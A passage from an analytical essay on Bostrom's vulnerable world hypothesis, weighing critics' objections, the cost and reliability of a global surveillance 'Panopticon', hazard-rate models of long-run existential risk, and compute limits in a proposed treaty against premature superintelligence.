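Maxwell Tabarrok doubts that governments could apply the principle well even in the easier cases. In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, he accepts that individual researchers should avoid obviously dangerous work, but he expects official rules to be imprecise and to delay antidotes along with black balls. If the United States or the United Nations banned laser enrichment, companies that wanted it for power stations would obey, but North Korea might not, and in that case the ban would mainly stop peaceful uses. This is a fair concern, but it leaves out how weapons technology spreads. A method that large companies have spent years perfecting is easier to copy or steal than one they abandoned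 early, so a ban that only companies obeyed could still slow down everyone else.

### Looking into the urn

Ćirković thinks Bostrom treats invention too much like a lottery. He would rather find the black balls in advance and leave them in the urn. To do this, he would use a map of possible technologies modelled on the "tech trees" in strategy games, which show which inventions players need before they can reach others. He compares the mapmaker to a good car mechanic, who hasn't memorized the manufacturer's documentation but knows what each group of parts does and which are likely to fail.

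Some of the tools already exist. Forecasters analyse patents, survey experts and run simulations, and researchers have combined such methods to study single industries, including aerospace. Exploratory engineers work out what known physics would allow long before anyone can build it. Ćirković admits that a comprehensive map is a long way off, but he puts the burden of proof on anyone who says it is impossible. He points out that experts have often been wrong about what technology could do. Orville Wright said no aircraft would fly from New York to Paris, and in 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann thought computers were near their limits.

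These examples support his proposal by showing that pessimists can be wrong. But they also weaken it, because they show leading experts misjudging the future of their own fields, and his map would depend on such judgements.

A good map would also be dangerous. Bostrom notes that assessing risks can increase them, because true information can help people do harm. In the easy nukes story, a map entry that mentioned glass, metal and a battery would reveal most of the weapon's design. Mapmakers would have to keep the most important parts secret or leave them vague. Governments could still use a vague map to see which fields to watch, and perhaps get several years' warning.

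### Changing what people want

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the danger from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent, because the number of attackers needed to cause a catastrophe could lie anywhere within several orders of magnitude. By the same reasoning, if that range covers four orders of magnitude, removing 90 per cent of willing attackers would prevent a catastrophe in about a quarter of cases, and removing 99 per cent in about half. Nobody knows how to achieve either reduction, and neither would help if a single attacker were enough.

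This result depends on knowing almost nothing about the invention. If people had good reason to think that devastation would take about 1,000 attackers, and 1,500 were willing, then halving the number of willing attackers would be enough to save civilization. Changing motives could therefore be an excellent remedy for a particular danger, even though it is a poor general one.

Bostrom accepts several exceptions of this kind. When a dangerous technique is new, perhaps only specialists in certain laboratories can use it, so screening job applicants could delay misuse by a few years. American institutions already vet people who handle dangerous pathogens, but an attacker could look for a country with looser rules, and the vetting restricts access to samples more than to information. In a Type-2a case such as the safe first strike, changing the attitudes of a few governments might be enough.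 He suggests that the standoff would be far less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

Bostrom expects greater altruism to help less in Type-2b cases, where millions of people each do a little harm for a small gain. If people became twice as altruistic, they would turn down a gain of up to 2 per cent of their income, instead of 1 per cent, to avoid contributing to a disaster. That would prevent only the disasters in which the gain was between 1 and 2 per cent. He adds that a small general increase in goodwill might do more good indirectly, by making it easier for societies to agree on stronger institutions.

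Ćirković objects that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of its members, and calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye, a young astrophysicist, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution. Years later, having come to despise humanity, she invites an alien civilization to invade the Earth. If Ćirković is right, resisting tyranny would make the world safer, and surveillance might create a need for more surveillance, as closer monitoring made more people want to destroy the society that monitored them.

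The evidence for this effect is thin. Ćirković relies on the novel and on scholarship about totalitarian ideology, and gives no data on how many would-be mass killers there have been or what drove them. Even in the novel, Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire whom radical environmentalism has turned against humanity. Bostrom's arithmetic also makes the effect less worrying. If halving the number of willing attackers makes only a small difference, so does doubling it. To make a large difference, repression would have to multiply their number many times over or produce a few people unusually well placed to do harm. The novel fits the second possibility, since Ye can contact the aliens only because the military has recruited her to work at a secret radio base.

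### The High-tech Panopticon

Keeping dangerous information secret, restricting materials and threatening punishment all fail against some possible black balls. Bostrom concludes that stabilizing the world against Type-1 vulnerabilities would require states to watch their citizens closely enough to catch anyone who begins preparing an act of mass destruction. How well this surveillance would work depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether they look different from innocent activity. He thinks it plausible that a state making full use of existing technology could deal with a considerable part of the range of Type-1 vulnerabilities.

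Bostrom illustrates preventive surveillance with an imaginary system called the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with microphones and cameras pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the recording to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer to explain or to show a better view, or can send an inspector, the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most buildings and vehicles.

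To protect privacy, the system's software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Software and human supervisors also check what the officers do. In another version, the software sends an anonymous clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities see the full recording only if at least 10 of them think it needs investigating. Bostrom says he chose the tag's Orwellian name as a reminder of the full range of ways such a system could be used.

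The cameras would make encryption useless against the authorities, who could see whatever people typed and read. Telling guilty from innocent activity would be harder. Someone building an easy nuke would have to put metal between two sheets of glass and connect a battery, which software could learn to recognize, but a biologist making a weapon might spend months doing things that look just like vaccine research. Brewer pointed out in 2022 that attackers could easily fool image-recognition systems and would have a strong incentive to learn how. Such systems have improved since then, but the Panopticon would have to withstand people who had years to look for a weakness.

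Bostrom describes a harsher measure that frightened governments might use without universal monitoring. They could imprison anyone who, according to some set of unreliable indicators, had more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support imprisoning 100 innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million worldwide were a plotter, catching all of them at that ratio would mean imprisoning about 8,000 plotters and 800,000 innocent people. He also mentions milder versions, such as denying suspects access to certain equipment or making only people on a watch list wear tags.

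### Checking the price

Bostrom says that if monitoring one person for a year cost around $140, monitoring everybody would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Whether this is right depends on the year and how one measures GDP.

According to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), the world produced $88.5 trillion in 2019 at market exchange rates, or $140.6 trillion at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. For 2026, the IMF projects $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates and $222.8 trillion at purchasing-power parity. The world had about 7.8 billion people in 2019. The United Nations projects 8.3 billion for July 2026, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

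| Year | Cost at $140 per person | Share of GDP at market rates | Share of GDP at purchasing-power parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1.09 trillion | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 2026 | $1.16 trillion | 0.9% | 0.5% |

Bostrom's claim was therefore true in 2019 at purchasing-power parity but false at market rates, where 1 per cent of GDP was about $113 per person. It is now true on both measures, partly because inflation has raised GDP in dollars while the $140 has stayed the same. Market rates are probably the better guide to the cost of cameras, chips and data storage, which countries buy at world prices. Purchasing-power parity is a better guide to local wages.

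The $140 is a much bigger uncertainty. Bostrom presents it as a price that monitoring might fall to, and does not work out what it would pay for. It comes to about 1.6 cents per hour of monitoring, which would have to cover the tag, data connection, storage, software, officers and police. Suppose the software falsely flagged each wearer once a week, and an officer spent five minutes on each alert. The world would need about 17 million officers working 40-hour weeks. If each officer cost $10,000 a year, they would take up about $21 of the $140. If each cost $50,000, they would take up about $104, leaving very little for everything else. If the software falsely flagged each wearer once a day, even the cheaper officers would cost more than $140.

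Bostrom thinks that at $140 the Panopticon would probably save money overall, because it would nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and reduce spending on courts and prisons. Governments would get these savings only by using it for far more than preventing mass destruction. Brewer sees this wider use as a danger, because once the equipment was in place, using it against lesser offences would cost little, and a semi-authoritarian leader could then use it against peaceful protest.

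### Why every state would have to take part

Suppose one malicious release of a pathogen could kill billions of people, and every country but one had a perfect Panopticon. An attacker could work in the remaining country, which would endanger everybody. Bostrom therefore considers it unacceptable for even one state to lack such controls unless it can prevent misuse almost perfectly in some other way. He compares a country that refused because its constitution protected privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if its institutions worked well otherwise. Other states would be entitled to complain, but he thinks they might have no reliable way to make it comply without effective global governance.

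Global governance would also deal with dangers from states themselves. In the safe first strike scenario, a world authority could order every country to dismantle its nuclear weapons and inspect as intrusively as necessary to make sure that none built more. It might keep an arsenal in case one did. In the worse global warming scenario, it could compel every state to cut emissions. Even perfect domestic policing would not help if governments never agreed on what to enforce.

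Bostrom concludes that surveillance and global governance together would stabilize the world against most vulnerabilities, but would do little about a true Type-0 accident, in which everyone wrongly believes that a technology is safe.

The global governance Bostrom has in mind is narrower than a full world government. It would have to prevent wars between great powers, stop arms races in weapons of mass destruction, control black-ball technologies and deal with the worst environmental problems. It would not need to settle trade disputes or make states cooperate on other matters. Similarly, the policing would need to suppress only acts that a very large majority strongly condemns.

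The argument does not require the governance to be legitimate. Bostrom says that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one superpower could in theory suffice if it were dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. He does not recommend this, but it follows if one considers only whether an arrangement could stop a catastrophe, and not whether people consented to it or would want to live under it.

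### Whose security, and whose power?

The political scientist Nathan Sears's *Existential Security* (2020) proposed a framework for protecting humanity that gives these political questions a more central place. Sears used "existential security" to mean a kind of security policy that aims at the survival of humankind, whereas Ord uses it to mean a state of lasting low risk. Sears argued that treating existential threats as matters of national security could make them worse. If he is right, relying on a superpower to stabilize the world in pursuit of its own security would be an especially risky way to achieve global governance.

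Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, a response to Sears, doubt that making humanity the thing to protect solves the problem. They draw on securitization theory from international relations, according to which leaders can justify measures that ordinary politics would not allow by convincing people that the survival of something they value is threatened. That has usually been a nation. If it becomes humanity, somebody still has to decide what humanity is and what it needs. In the past, people who claimed to speak for humanity or civilization often excluded those they called savages. Hobson and Corry warn that existential security could become "the practices of a global security elite" that extend existing inequalities between countries.

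Hobson and Corry also object to treating risks as threats. A threat is direct and looming, like an army at the border, whereas a risk concerns conditions that might make some future harm possible. Emergency powers against an army can end when the army leaves. The conditions that make a dangerous invention possible include education, laboratories and curiosity, so emergency powers aimed at them could spread very widely and have no natural end. Hobson and Corry call the vulnerable world hypothesis the most dramatic indication so far of where uncritical thinking about security may lead.

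Hobson and Corry do not offer another way to stop someone who can build an easy nuke. Their criticism concerns who would declare that Bostrom's emergency has begun and, later, that it is over. If one superpower provides the global governance, its government makes both decisions and holds the power in between.

Ćirković thinks these critics have misunderstood Bostrom, whose measures would increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the size of the threat. This reasonably describes Bostrom's intent, but it assumes that people can tell how large the threat is. Bostrom says that governments might be unable to explain a danger publicly without helping attackers. Citizens would then have to trust the government's word that its new powers were proportionate.

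### Building the system before the danger appears

Bostrom thinks that waiting until a black ball is in sight before accepting surveillance or stronger global governance would probably mean acting too late. His main historical example is the Cold War. For decades both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, and they could have greatly reduced it by dismantling most of their weapons. Instead, the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms and achieved only limited disarmament.

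Bostrom argues that international agreements take so long because governments have to explain the problem, answer objections, negotiate terms and set up institutions. One country may hold out for decades, and by the time it is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. He acknowledges in a note that the Montreal Protocol successfully dealt with damage to the ozone layer, though he considers the response to global warming much less encouraging.

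Surveillance could also come too late. In Bostrom's example, a leading biology laboratory publishes a result in the journal *Science*, and a week later a blogger explains how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. People might even deny the danger until it was too late to respond.

He therefore suggests a standby system, which states would build in advance and leave mostly unused. In his terms, the world would already have left one part of the semi-anarchic default condition, because states could police people effectively when they needed to.

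A standby surveillance system would work only against dangers the authorities knew about. If a published discovery let five people make a deadly pathogen in a year, switching the system on the next day might catch them in time, but if the five made the discovery themselves and kept it secret, nobody would know to switch it on. Engineers would also find it hard to show that a dormant system was reliable without running it on many people.

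Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez to show how an unused surveillance system could be dangerous. Sanchez imagines a government that makes everyone install cameras at home but turns them on only with a warrant. Officials might obey the law for years, but the cameras would still be hard to remove, and they would be available to any later government that panicked or wanted to crush its opponents. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" because a would-be dictator would only have to switch on a system that was already built.

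Bostrom makes two arguments in reply. A system could have safeguards, such as requiring several independent parties to agree before it can operate. And a careful project begun in calm times might make tyranny less likely overall, if it replaced a reckless one that a government would otherwise start in a crisis. But requiring more parties to agree makes the system slower to turn on, and Bostrom wanted a standby system because the world might have only hours to respond. The second argument also assumes that a frightened government would leave the safeguards in place, when it might find removing them easier than building a whole system from scratch.

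The case for building controls early is weaker if people are likely to get a warning. Ćirković's map might provide one, and so might the textures Bostrom himself imagines on the balls. With ten years' notice, states could design the controls around the actual danger instead of preparing for every possible one.

### Would the total risk fall?

Tabarrok argues that a global surveillance state would probably make catastrophe more likely. He leaves aside the objections to the Panopticon that many people would raise because they value freedom or privacy.

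He observes that states and empires caused the events that came closest to Bostrom's threshold. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's people, and by his estimate the governments of Communist China and the Soviet Union together killed around 100 million. A government that had to prevent black balls permanently would need to stay in power indefinitely, which would give it reason to crush dissent. It would also have reason to hold back any invention that might enrich its rivals, as trade and industry once enriched people who went on to challenge Europe's feudal landowners.

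Tabarrok adds that such a state would need powerful weapons to keep control and advanced AI to watch everyone, so it would itself develop some of the most dangerous technologies. It also might not use its power well. Governments could already stop subsidizing fossil fuels and wasteful farming, but most continue because the subsidies benefit influential groups. He thinks a world government would face the same pressures, with no rival to limit the damage.

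Bostrom warns that a world government would be a single point of failure. In a note, he imagines rulers who kill much of their own population because an AI police force can suppress any revolt and robots can replace the workers. But he thinks the same technology would often remove the motive, since it would make rulers so secure and rich that they would gain little from mass murder.

Brewer worries about people further down the hierarchy, because malicious people would try to get jobs in the surveillance administration if surveillance closed off other ways of causing mass harm. She also expects that a system that seemed to work would lead everyone else to prepare less for the attacks it missed. She prefers several overlapping defences, so that no single failure could be fatal.

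In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp call the general problem "response risk", the danger that people who study existential risk will recommend remedies that do more harm than good. They want the field to be open about its moral and factual assumptions and to make its judgements more democratically.

These critics would have to show that a global Panopticon would add more risk than it removed. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a Type-1 black ball will devastate civilization this century, and that the Panopticon would prevent half of such disasters. It would then reduce the risk by five percentage points, so the total risk would rise if the regime that ran it had more than a 5 per cent chance of causing something equally bad. The regime would have to be safer still if permanent tyranny is worse than a disaster from which humanity can recover.

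Tabarrok gives good reasons to think the regime would pose a substantial risk, but he does not show that it would be the larger of the two risks. A world government might prevent conquests like those of the Mongols, though he points out that many of the deadliest events in history took place within a single state's borders. Intensive surveillance limited to a few dangerous decades would also be less risky than a permanent system, provided somebody could take the powers back from the people who held them.

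Bostrom's defenders reply that he never claimed surveillance would lower the total risk, and gave only a reason for it that other reasons might outweigh. This answers critics who treat the Panopticon as his recommendation, but it works less well against Tabarrok. Surveillance that caused as many catastrophes as it prevented would not reduce overall risk, however likely the hypothesis was. The strength of Bostrom's reason therefore depends on how well the system would work and who would control it, as well as on how likely the hypothesis is. He mostly leaves the questions of effectiveness and control for others to investigate.

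Bostrom's defenders have a better answer to the suggestion that vaccines or protective equipment could replace surveillance. If such defences would reliably arrive in time, the pathogen would not devastate civilization by default, so it would not be a black ball. This makes the elimination argument harder to refute, but only because the definition of a black ball assumes that ordinary defences fail. The argument can show what people would need if such an invention existed, but not whether one does.

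In practice, Bostrom and Tabarrok would start with similar measures. Bostrom suggests beginning where black balls seem most likely, by tracking important biological materials and equipment, checking the customers of biotechnology suppliers and improving protection for whistleblowers. Tabarrok accepts that moderately more policing of risky technologies could do some good, and says that agreements and monitoring have helped restrain nuclear weapons. But Bostrom warns that such partial measures cover only some possible dangers and may not work for long, while Tabarrok would be reluctant to go much further.

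## Models of risk over time: whether such security could ever be finished

Watching everybody for 30 years would be easier to justify than watching them forever, so the case for surveillance depends heavily on whether a vulnerability ever ends, either because protection becomes affordable or because people lose the dangerous ability.

### Closing a vulnerability or only containing it

Losing the ability would take a severe technological decline, and even that might not be enough. Bostrom notes that a society too backward to build nuclear bombs could still have a large stock of old ones. If its technology recovered, it would also relearn how to build them.

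Protection is the more attractive way to end the need for surveillance. A cheap vaccine that worked against every engineered virus would close a vulnerability in biology, so nobody would need to watch biologists afterwards. But Bostrom thinks such protection may be impossible against nuclear weapons, so an invention like easy nukes could leave the world permanently vulnerable, even at technological maturity.

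Surveillance does neither of these things. In a world with easy nukes and a perfect High-tech Panopticon, anyone would still be able to make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery, but the police would intervene in time. Bostrom would call this world stabilized, but its vulnerability would still be open, and the danger would return if the system stopped working. Surveillance could therefore be temporary only if something else eventually closed the vulnerability.

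### What a small constant risk adds up to

The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe in a given period if none has happened yet. If this rate is a constant r, the chance of surviving n periods is (1 − r)ⁿ, and catastrophe comes after 1/r periods on average.

| Hazard rate per year | Average wait | Chance of surviving 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 37% | 0.004% | almost zero |
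| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Lowering a constant risk delays catastrophe on average, but the chance of surviving still shrinks towards zero over time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give the general condition for indefinite survival to be possible. If the hazard rate added up over all future time is T, the chance of surviving indefinitely is e⁻ᵀ, which is above zero only if T is finite.

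A falling risk does not always meet this condition. Suppose the risk is 1/2 in one century, 1/3 in the next, then 1/4, and so on. After n centuries the chance of having survived is 1/(n + 1), which goes to zero. If the risks are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of survival never falls below one half. Ord's example of a 1 per cent risk that shrinks by a tenth each century also meets the condition, because its risks add up to only 10 per cent.

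A surveillance regime would bring a hazard rate of its own. A world authority that stopped every attacker but had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of collapsing, or of coming under the control of people who bring about a catastrophe themselves, would have the prospects shown in the middle row of the table. Better surveillance could not reduce the total risk below the part that comes from the regime. Bostrom mentions that leaders with great powers of surveillance might be more prone to foolish decisions that cause accidents, which could make this part larger than expected.

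A collapse need not be fatal, because somebody might rebuild the system in time. If only one collapse in ten led to catastrophe, the hazard rate would be 0.01 per cent a year. But that rate is still constant, so the total hazard over all future years is still infinite. For the total to stay finite, the regime's annual chance of failure would have to keep falling quickly enough. A regime that became almost impossible to overthrow might manage this, but it would be just as hard to remove if it turned out to be a bad one.

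Nobody can survive for ever, so it would be unreasonable to reject a policy for failing to achieve this. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural disasters have less than a one in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year, and leave natural risks aside. If man-made risk fell to that level, most people would probably consider the job finished. The imaginary authority's risk of 0.1 per cent a year is 870 times higher. The authority would be much better suited to a temporary task, since it would have a 97 per cent chance of lasting 30 years.

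### The time of perils

Many people who think existential risk is high today expect it to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan used the term "time of perils" for the period after a civilization gains the power to destroy itself, when it must learn to control that power or perish. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad uses a series of models to show how much the case for reducing existential risk depends on the expectation that the risk will fall.

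He starts with a Simple Model, taken from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, in which every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Extinction is the only existential catastrophe it includes. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the future is worth four centuries, and at 0.1 per cent it is worth 999.

Suppose a policy reduces the risk in the present century by a fraction f and has no effect later. In the Simple Model, the policy is worth fv, however high the risk is. Doubling r doubles the chance that the policy will prevent an extinction, but it also halves the expected future afterwards. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century's value, whether the risk falls from 20 per cent to 10 or from 2 per cent to 1.

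A permanent reduction is worth more. If a policy reduces the risk by a fraction f in every century, its value is v/r multiplied by f/(1 − f). A Panopticon that permanently halved a risk of 20 per cent per century would raise the expected future from four centuries to nine, so it would be worth five centuries. That is a large benefit, but far smaller than the astronomical figures some writers on existential risk have in mind.

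Thorstad also considers the case where later centuries are better or more populous. If the value of each century grows with the square of its number, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5v when the risk is 20 per cent per century, and 49,950v when it is 0.2 per cent. Reducing the risk therefore looks less valuable to someone who thinks it is high, unless they also expect things to improve.

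To model that expectation, Thorstad assumes that the risk stays at r for N centuries and then drops to a lower level for good. If V is the value of a future at the lower level, reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹V.

The left-hand part covers the dangerous centuries and cannot exceed v. The rest is the extra chance of reaching safety, multiplied by what safety is worth. If the risk is 20 per cent per century for two centuries and 0.01 per cent per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160v. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth only 3v. If it lasts two centuries but the later risk is 1 per cent per century, the cut is worth 1.6v.

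By the same sums, surveillance looks much better as a temporary measure. A Panopticon that halved the risk during two dangerous centuries would raise the chance of getting through them from 64 to 81 per cent. If the risk then fell to 0.01 per cent per century, this would add about 1,700 centuries to humanity's expected future, compared with five if the danger never ended. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends these models to more complicated patterns of risk and to policies whose effects last for different lengths of time. Duration matters a great deal for a surveillance regime, which might not outlive the danger.

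Thorstad doubts that existential risk will fall far enough or soon enough. Pessimists think it is high because new technology has given people more destructive power, and future technology will presumably give them more still. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, for example, in Ord's case, through more unity between nations. Thorstad answers that if a country with 5 per cent of the world's people started acting for everyone, it would be acting for 20 times as many people, and so might care up to 20 times as much about existential risk. He thinks the pessimist needs a change orders of magnitude larger. This is a fair reply about motives, but Bostrom wants global governance mainly because it could compel states to cooperate, whatever their motives.

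Settling other planets would help against asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts all natural existential risk over the next century at about one in 10,000, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole, so removing it would barely reduce the total.

*Duration of the time of perils* quotes a more specific case for optimism from the researcher Carl Shulman, who thinks it quite likely that the rate of existential catastrophe will approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives. He expects cheap and widespread detection, barriers and sterilization to make people immune to biological attack, and local production to make economies easier to restart. Such improvements would close vulnerabilities in Bostrom's sense, but they do not show that every possible weapon has an affordable defence. Detection on that scale might also involve a lot of surveillance, though more of germs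 than of people.

Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI will end the time of perils by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks, which he says is too large a subject for his paper. That possibility is the one most like Bostrom's remedy, so Thorstad's doubts do not settle whether the remedy could end the danger. Such an entity would still need its own hazard rate to keep falling.

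### Whether wealth would make the world safer

Thorstad thinks the best argument for expecting the risk to fall is probably an economic one. Some economists think that pollution rises as a poor country industrializes and falls once its people are rich enough to prefer cleaner air to more goods, a pattern called the environmental Kuznets curve. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that existential risk might follow a similar curve, and later rebuilt the model with the economist Philip Trammell.

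In the version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the level of technology, A, sets the most that people could consume, and it grows at a constant rate g. A planner chooses what share of this maximum, x, people actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, for instance by banning risky processes or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

δ = kAᵅxᵝ,

where k is a constant, α and β are both positive, and β is greater than α and greater than 1. New technology makes the world more dangerous unless people give up more for safety. Another number, γ, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

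While the world is poor, the planner sacrifices no consumption for safety, and the hazard rate rises with technology. As people grow richer, they have more to lose and value extra consumption less, so the planner starts to sacrifice some. If γ is greater than 1, the hazard rate eventually falls by a steady percentage each year, so the total risk over all time is finite and civilization has a chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is 1, the hazard rate falls too slowly for the total to be finite, like the series 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. If γ is below 1, the hazard rate settles at a constant level and catastrophe is certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concentrate on values above 1, which they say match the economic evidence.

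They illustrate this with a simulation in which technology grows by 2 per cent a year, γ is 1.5 and the hazard rate today is about 0.1 per cent a year. In the simulation, the hazard rate starts to fall after about 25 years, and civilization has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. They chose some of the numbers to make the curve easy to see, so the 65 per cent is not a forecast.

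Even in this hopeful case, people must keep working to stay safe forever. With the numbers in the simulation, the hazard rate eventually falls by about 0.4 per cent a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. The share of potential output that people consume halves roughly every 58 years, as more and more goes to safety. They still get richer, but their consumption grows by 0.8 per cent a year instead of 2 per cent. If some of that sacrifice took the form of surveillance or bans, those controls would probably grow stricter for as long as technology advanced.

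The model also assumes away Bostrom's worst case. Because β is greater than α, people can always reduce the danger without becoming poorer, by spending all the gains from new technology on safety. If β were no greater than α, they could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall towards zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe as destroying civilization by other means. People could face this choice in a permanently vulnerable world, where attack keeps its advantage however much they spend on defence. We cannot determine from economic theory which kind of world we live in.

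Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's 2020 version treated consumption as the source of danger, when most pessimists worry about technology. The later model largely answers this, since technology now raises the hazard rate directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe it is robust to his criticism. Thorstad also pointed out that safety research can be dangerous. A system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could be used to send one towards it, and Ord thinks developing it would be a bad idea for that reason.

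His remaining objection is harder to answer. The model has one planner who chooses the best policy for everybody, so in Bostrom's terms it assumes that the problem of global governance is already solved. The real world has many governments, and each would prefer the others to pay for safety. A commenter on an early draft, in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, added that a government afraid of conquest may build dangerous weapons however rich it is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise notes that a lack of coordination could keep the risk from falling. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could overturn their result.

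### Whether stopping would be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that whether giving up invention would end the danger depends on whether the danger comes from discovering a technology or from having it. They cite Bostrom's urn, in which each ball drawn is a new invention, as an example of danger from discovery. If discovery is the only danger, a complete halt is the safest course, because no more balls are drawn.

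If the danger comes from existing technology, halting technological development leaves the hazard rate unchanged forever, so catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition a century ago. The world might be safer for a while, but people would then have to go through the nuclear standoffs and the risks of biotechnology again, and if this happened enough times, they would presumably fail to get through them.

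A black ball involves both kinds of danger, because drawing it is a single event but the danger continues afterwards. A later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), finds that if any risky technology already exists, the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may be high. This supports Tabarrok's case for developing antidotes quickly, but only on average across technologies, so it gives no reason to speed up work on a particular weapon.

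### How few attackers a system could miss

A constant hazard rate doesn't show that surveillance would have to catch people every day. Suppose that each of the roughly 8,000 undeterrable people in Bostrom's estimate makes one independent attempt a year, and that a single success is fatal, as it could be with an engineered pathogen.

If there are 8,000 attempts a year and the system misses a fraction m of them, civilization's chance of surviving the year is (1 − m)⁸⁰⁰⁰. For this to be 90 per cent, the system can miss only about 1.3 attempts per 100,000. A 90 per cent chance of surviving a century, with 800,000 attempts, would require it to miss only about 1.3 per 10 million. A system that caught 99.9 per cent of attackers would miss about eight a year, and civilization would have roughly one chance in 3,000 of surviving that year.

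These figures are probably too demanding, because people in prison cannot try again. Suppose the police arrest all 8,000 in the first year and about 130 new attackers appear each year after that, roughly enough to replace 8,000 people over 60 years. There would then be about 21,000 attempts in a century, and the system could miss at most about five per million. With Deutsch's guess of about 80 dangerous people, each trying once a year, it could miss at most 1.3 per 1,000 over one year, or 1.3 per 100,000 over a century. If most attackers are incompetent, as Brewer suggests, it could miss more.

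A less destructive weapon would also leave more room for error, because if each attacker could destroy only one city, no single missed attack would devastate civilization. But a system that stopped 99 per cent of 8,000 attempts a year would still let attackers destroy 80 cities annually.

The limit on misses applies to the whole process. The software has to detect the attacker, a person has to agree that something is wrong, and the police have to arrive in time. If officers dismissed one true alarm in 1,000, eight attackers a year would get through even if the software were perfect.

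Bostrom suggests showing each suspicious clip to 100 random citizens and investigating if at least 10 are worried. The panel's reliability would depend heavily on how likely each citizen was to recognize a real plot. If each independently had a 30 per cent chance, the panel would miss only about four plots in 10 million. If the chance were 20 per cent, it would miss about one in 430, or nearly 19 of the 8,000. Real citizens' judgments would not be fully independent, since a disguise that fooled one person would probably fool many others.

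False alarms, however, are a reason to accuse fewer people. If the system wrongly accused one innocent person in 1,000 each year, it would accuse eight million people along with the 8,000 plotters. To keep to 100 innocent people for every plotter, the ratio Bostrom thinks a frightened public would accept, it could wrongly accuse only one person in 10,000 each year. If it judged everybody once a day, that limit would allow only about one false accusation in 3.65 million judgements.

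Making the system more sensitive means it misses fewer plotters but flags more innocent people. Suppose the software gives everyone a suspicion score, and the scores of plotters and innocent people follow separate bell curves of the same width. For the software to miss only 1.3 in 100,000 plotters and flag only one in 10,000 innocent people, the two groups' average scores would have to be nearly eight standard deviations apart. For comparison, the average heights of men and women differ by about two. Someone assembling an easy nuke might stand out that clearly, but a biologist whose weapons research resembles vaccine research almost certainly would not.

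### A moving target: limits on computing power

These calculations assume that the system always looks for the same thing. If a dangerous act gets easier every year, a system that was good enough when it was built will become inadequate even if it still works as designed. Proposed limits on AI training show how quickly this could happen.

Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic steps, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations), and many specialized chips, which inspectors could look for. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base a draft treaty on these requirements in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction.

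The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a powerful type of AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

But engineers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. It bases this on 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, with models and tests placed on a common scale. Scher and colleagues use an earlier estimate of threefold. The table shows how the computation needed to train a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would fall.

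| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain over four years | FLOP needed after four years | Time until the model needs less than 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 81-fold | 1.2 × 10²² | 4.2 years |
| Sixfold | about 1,300-fold | 7.7 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 years |

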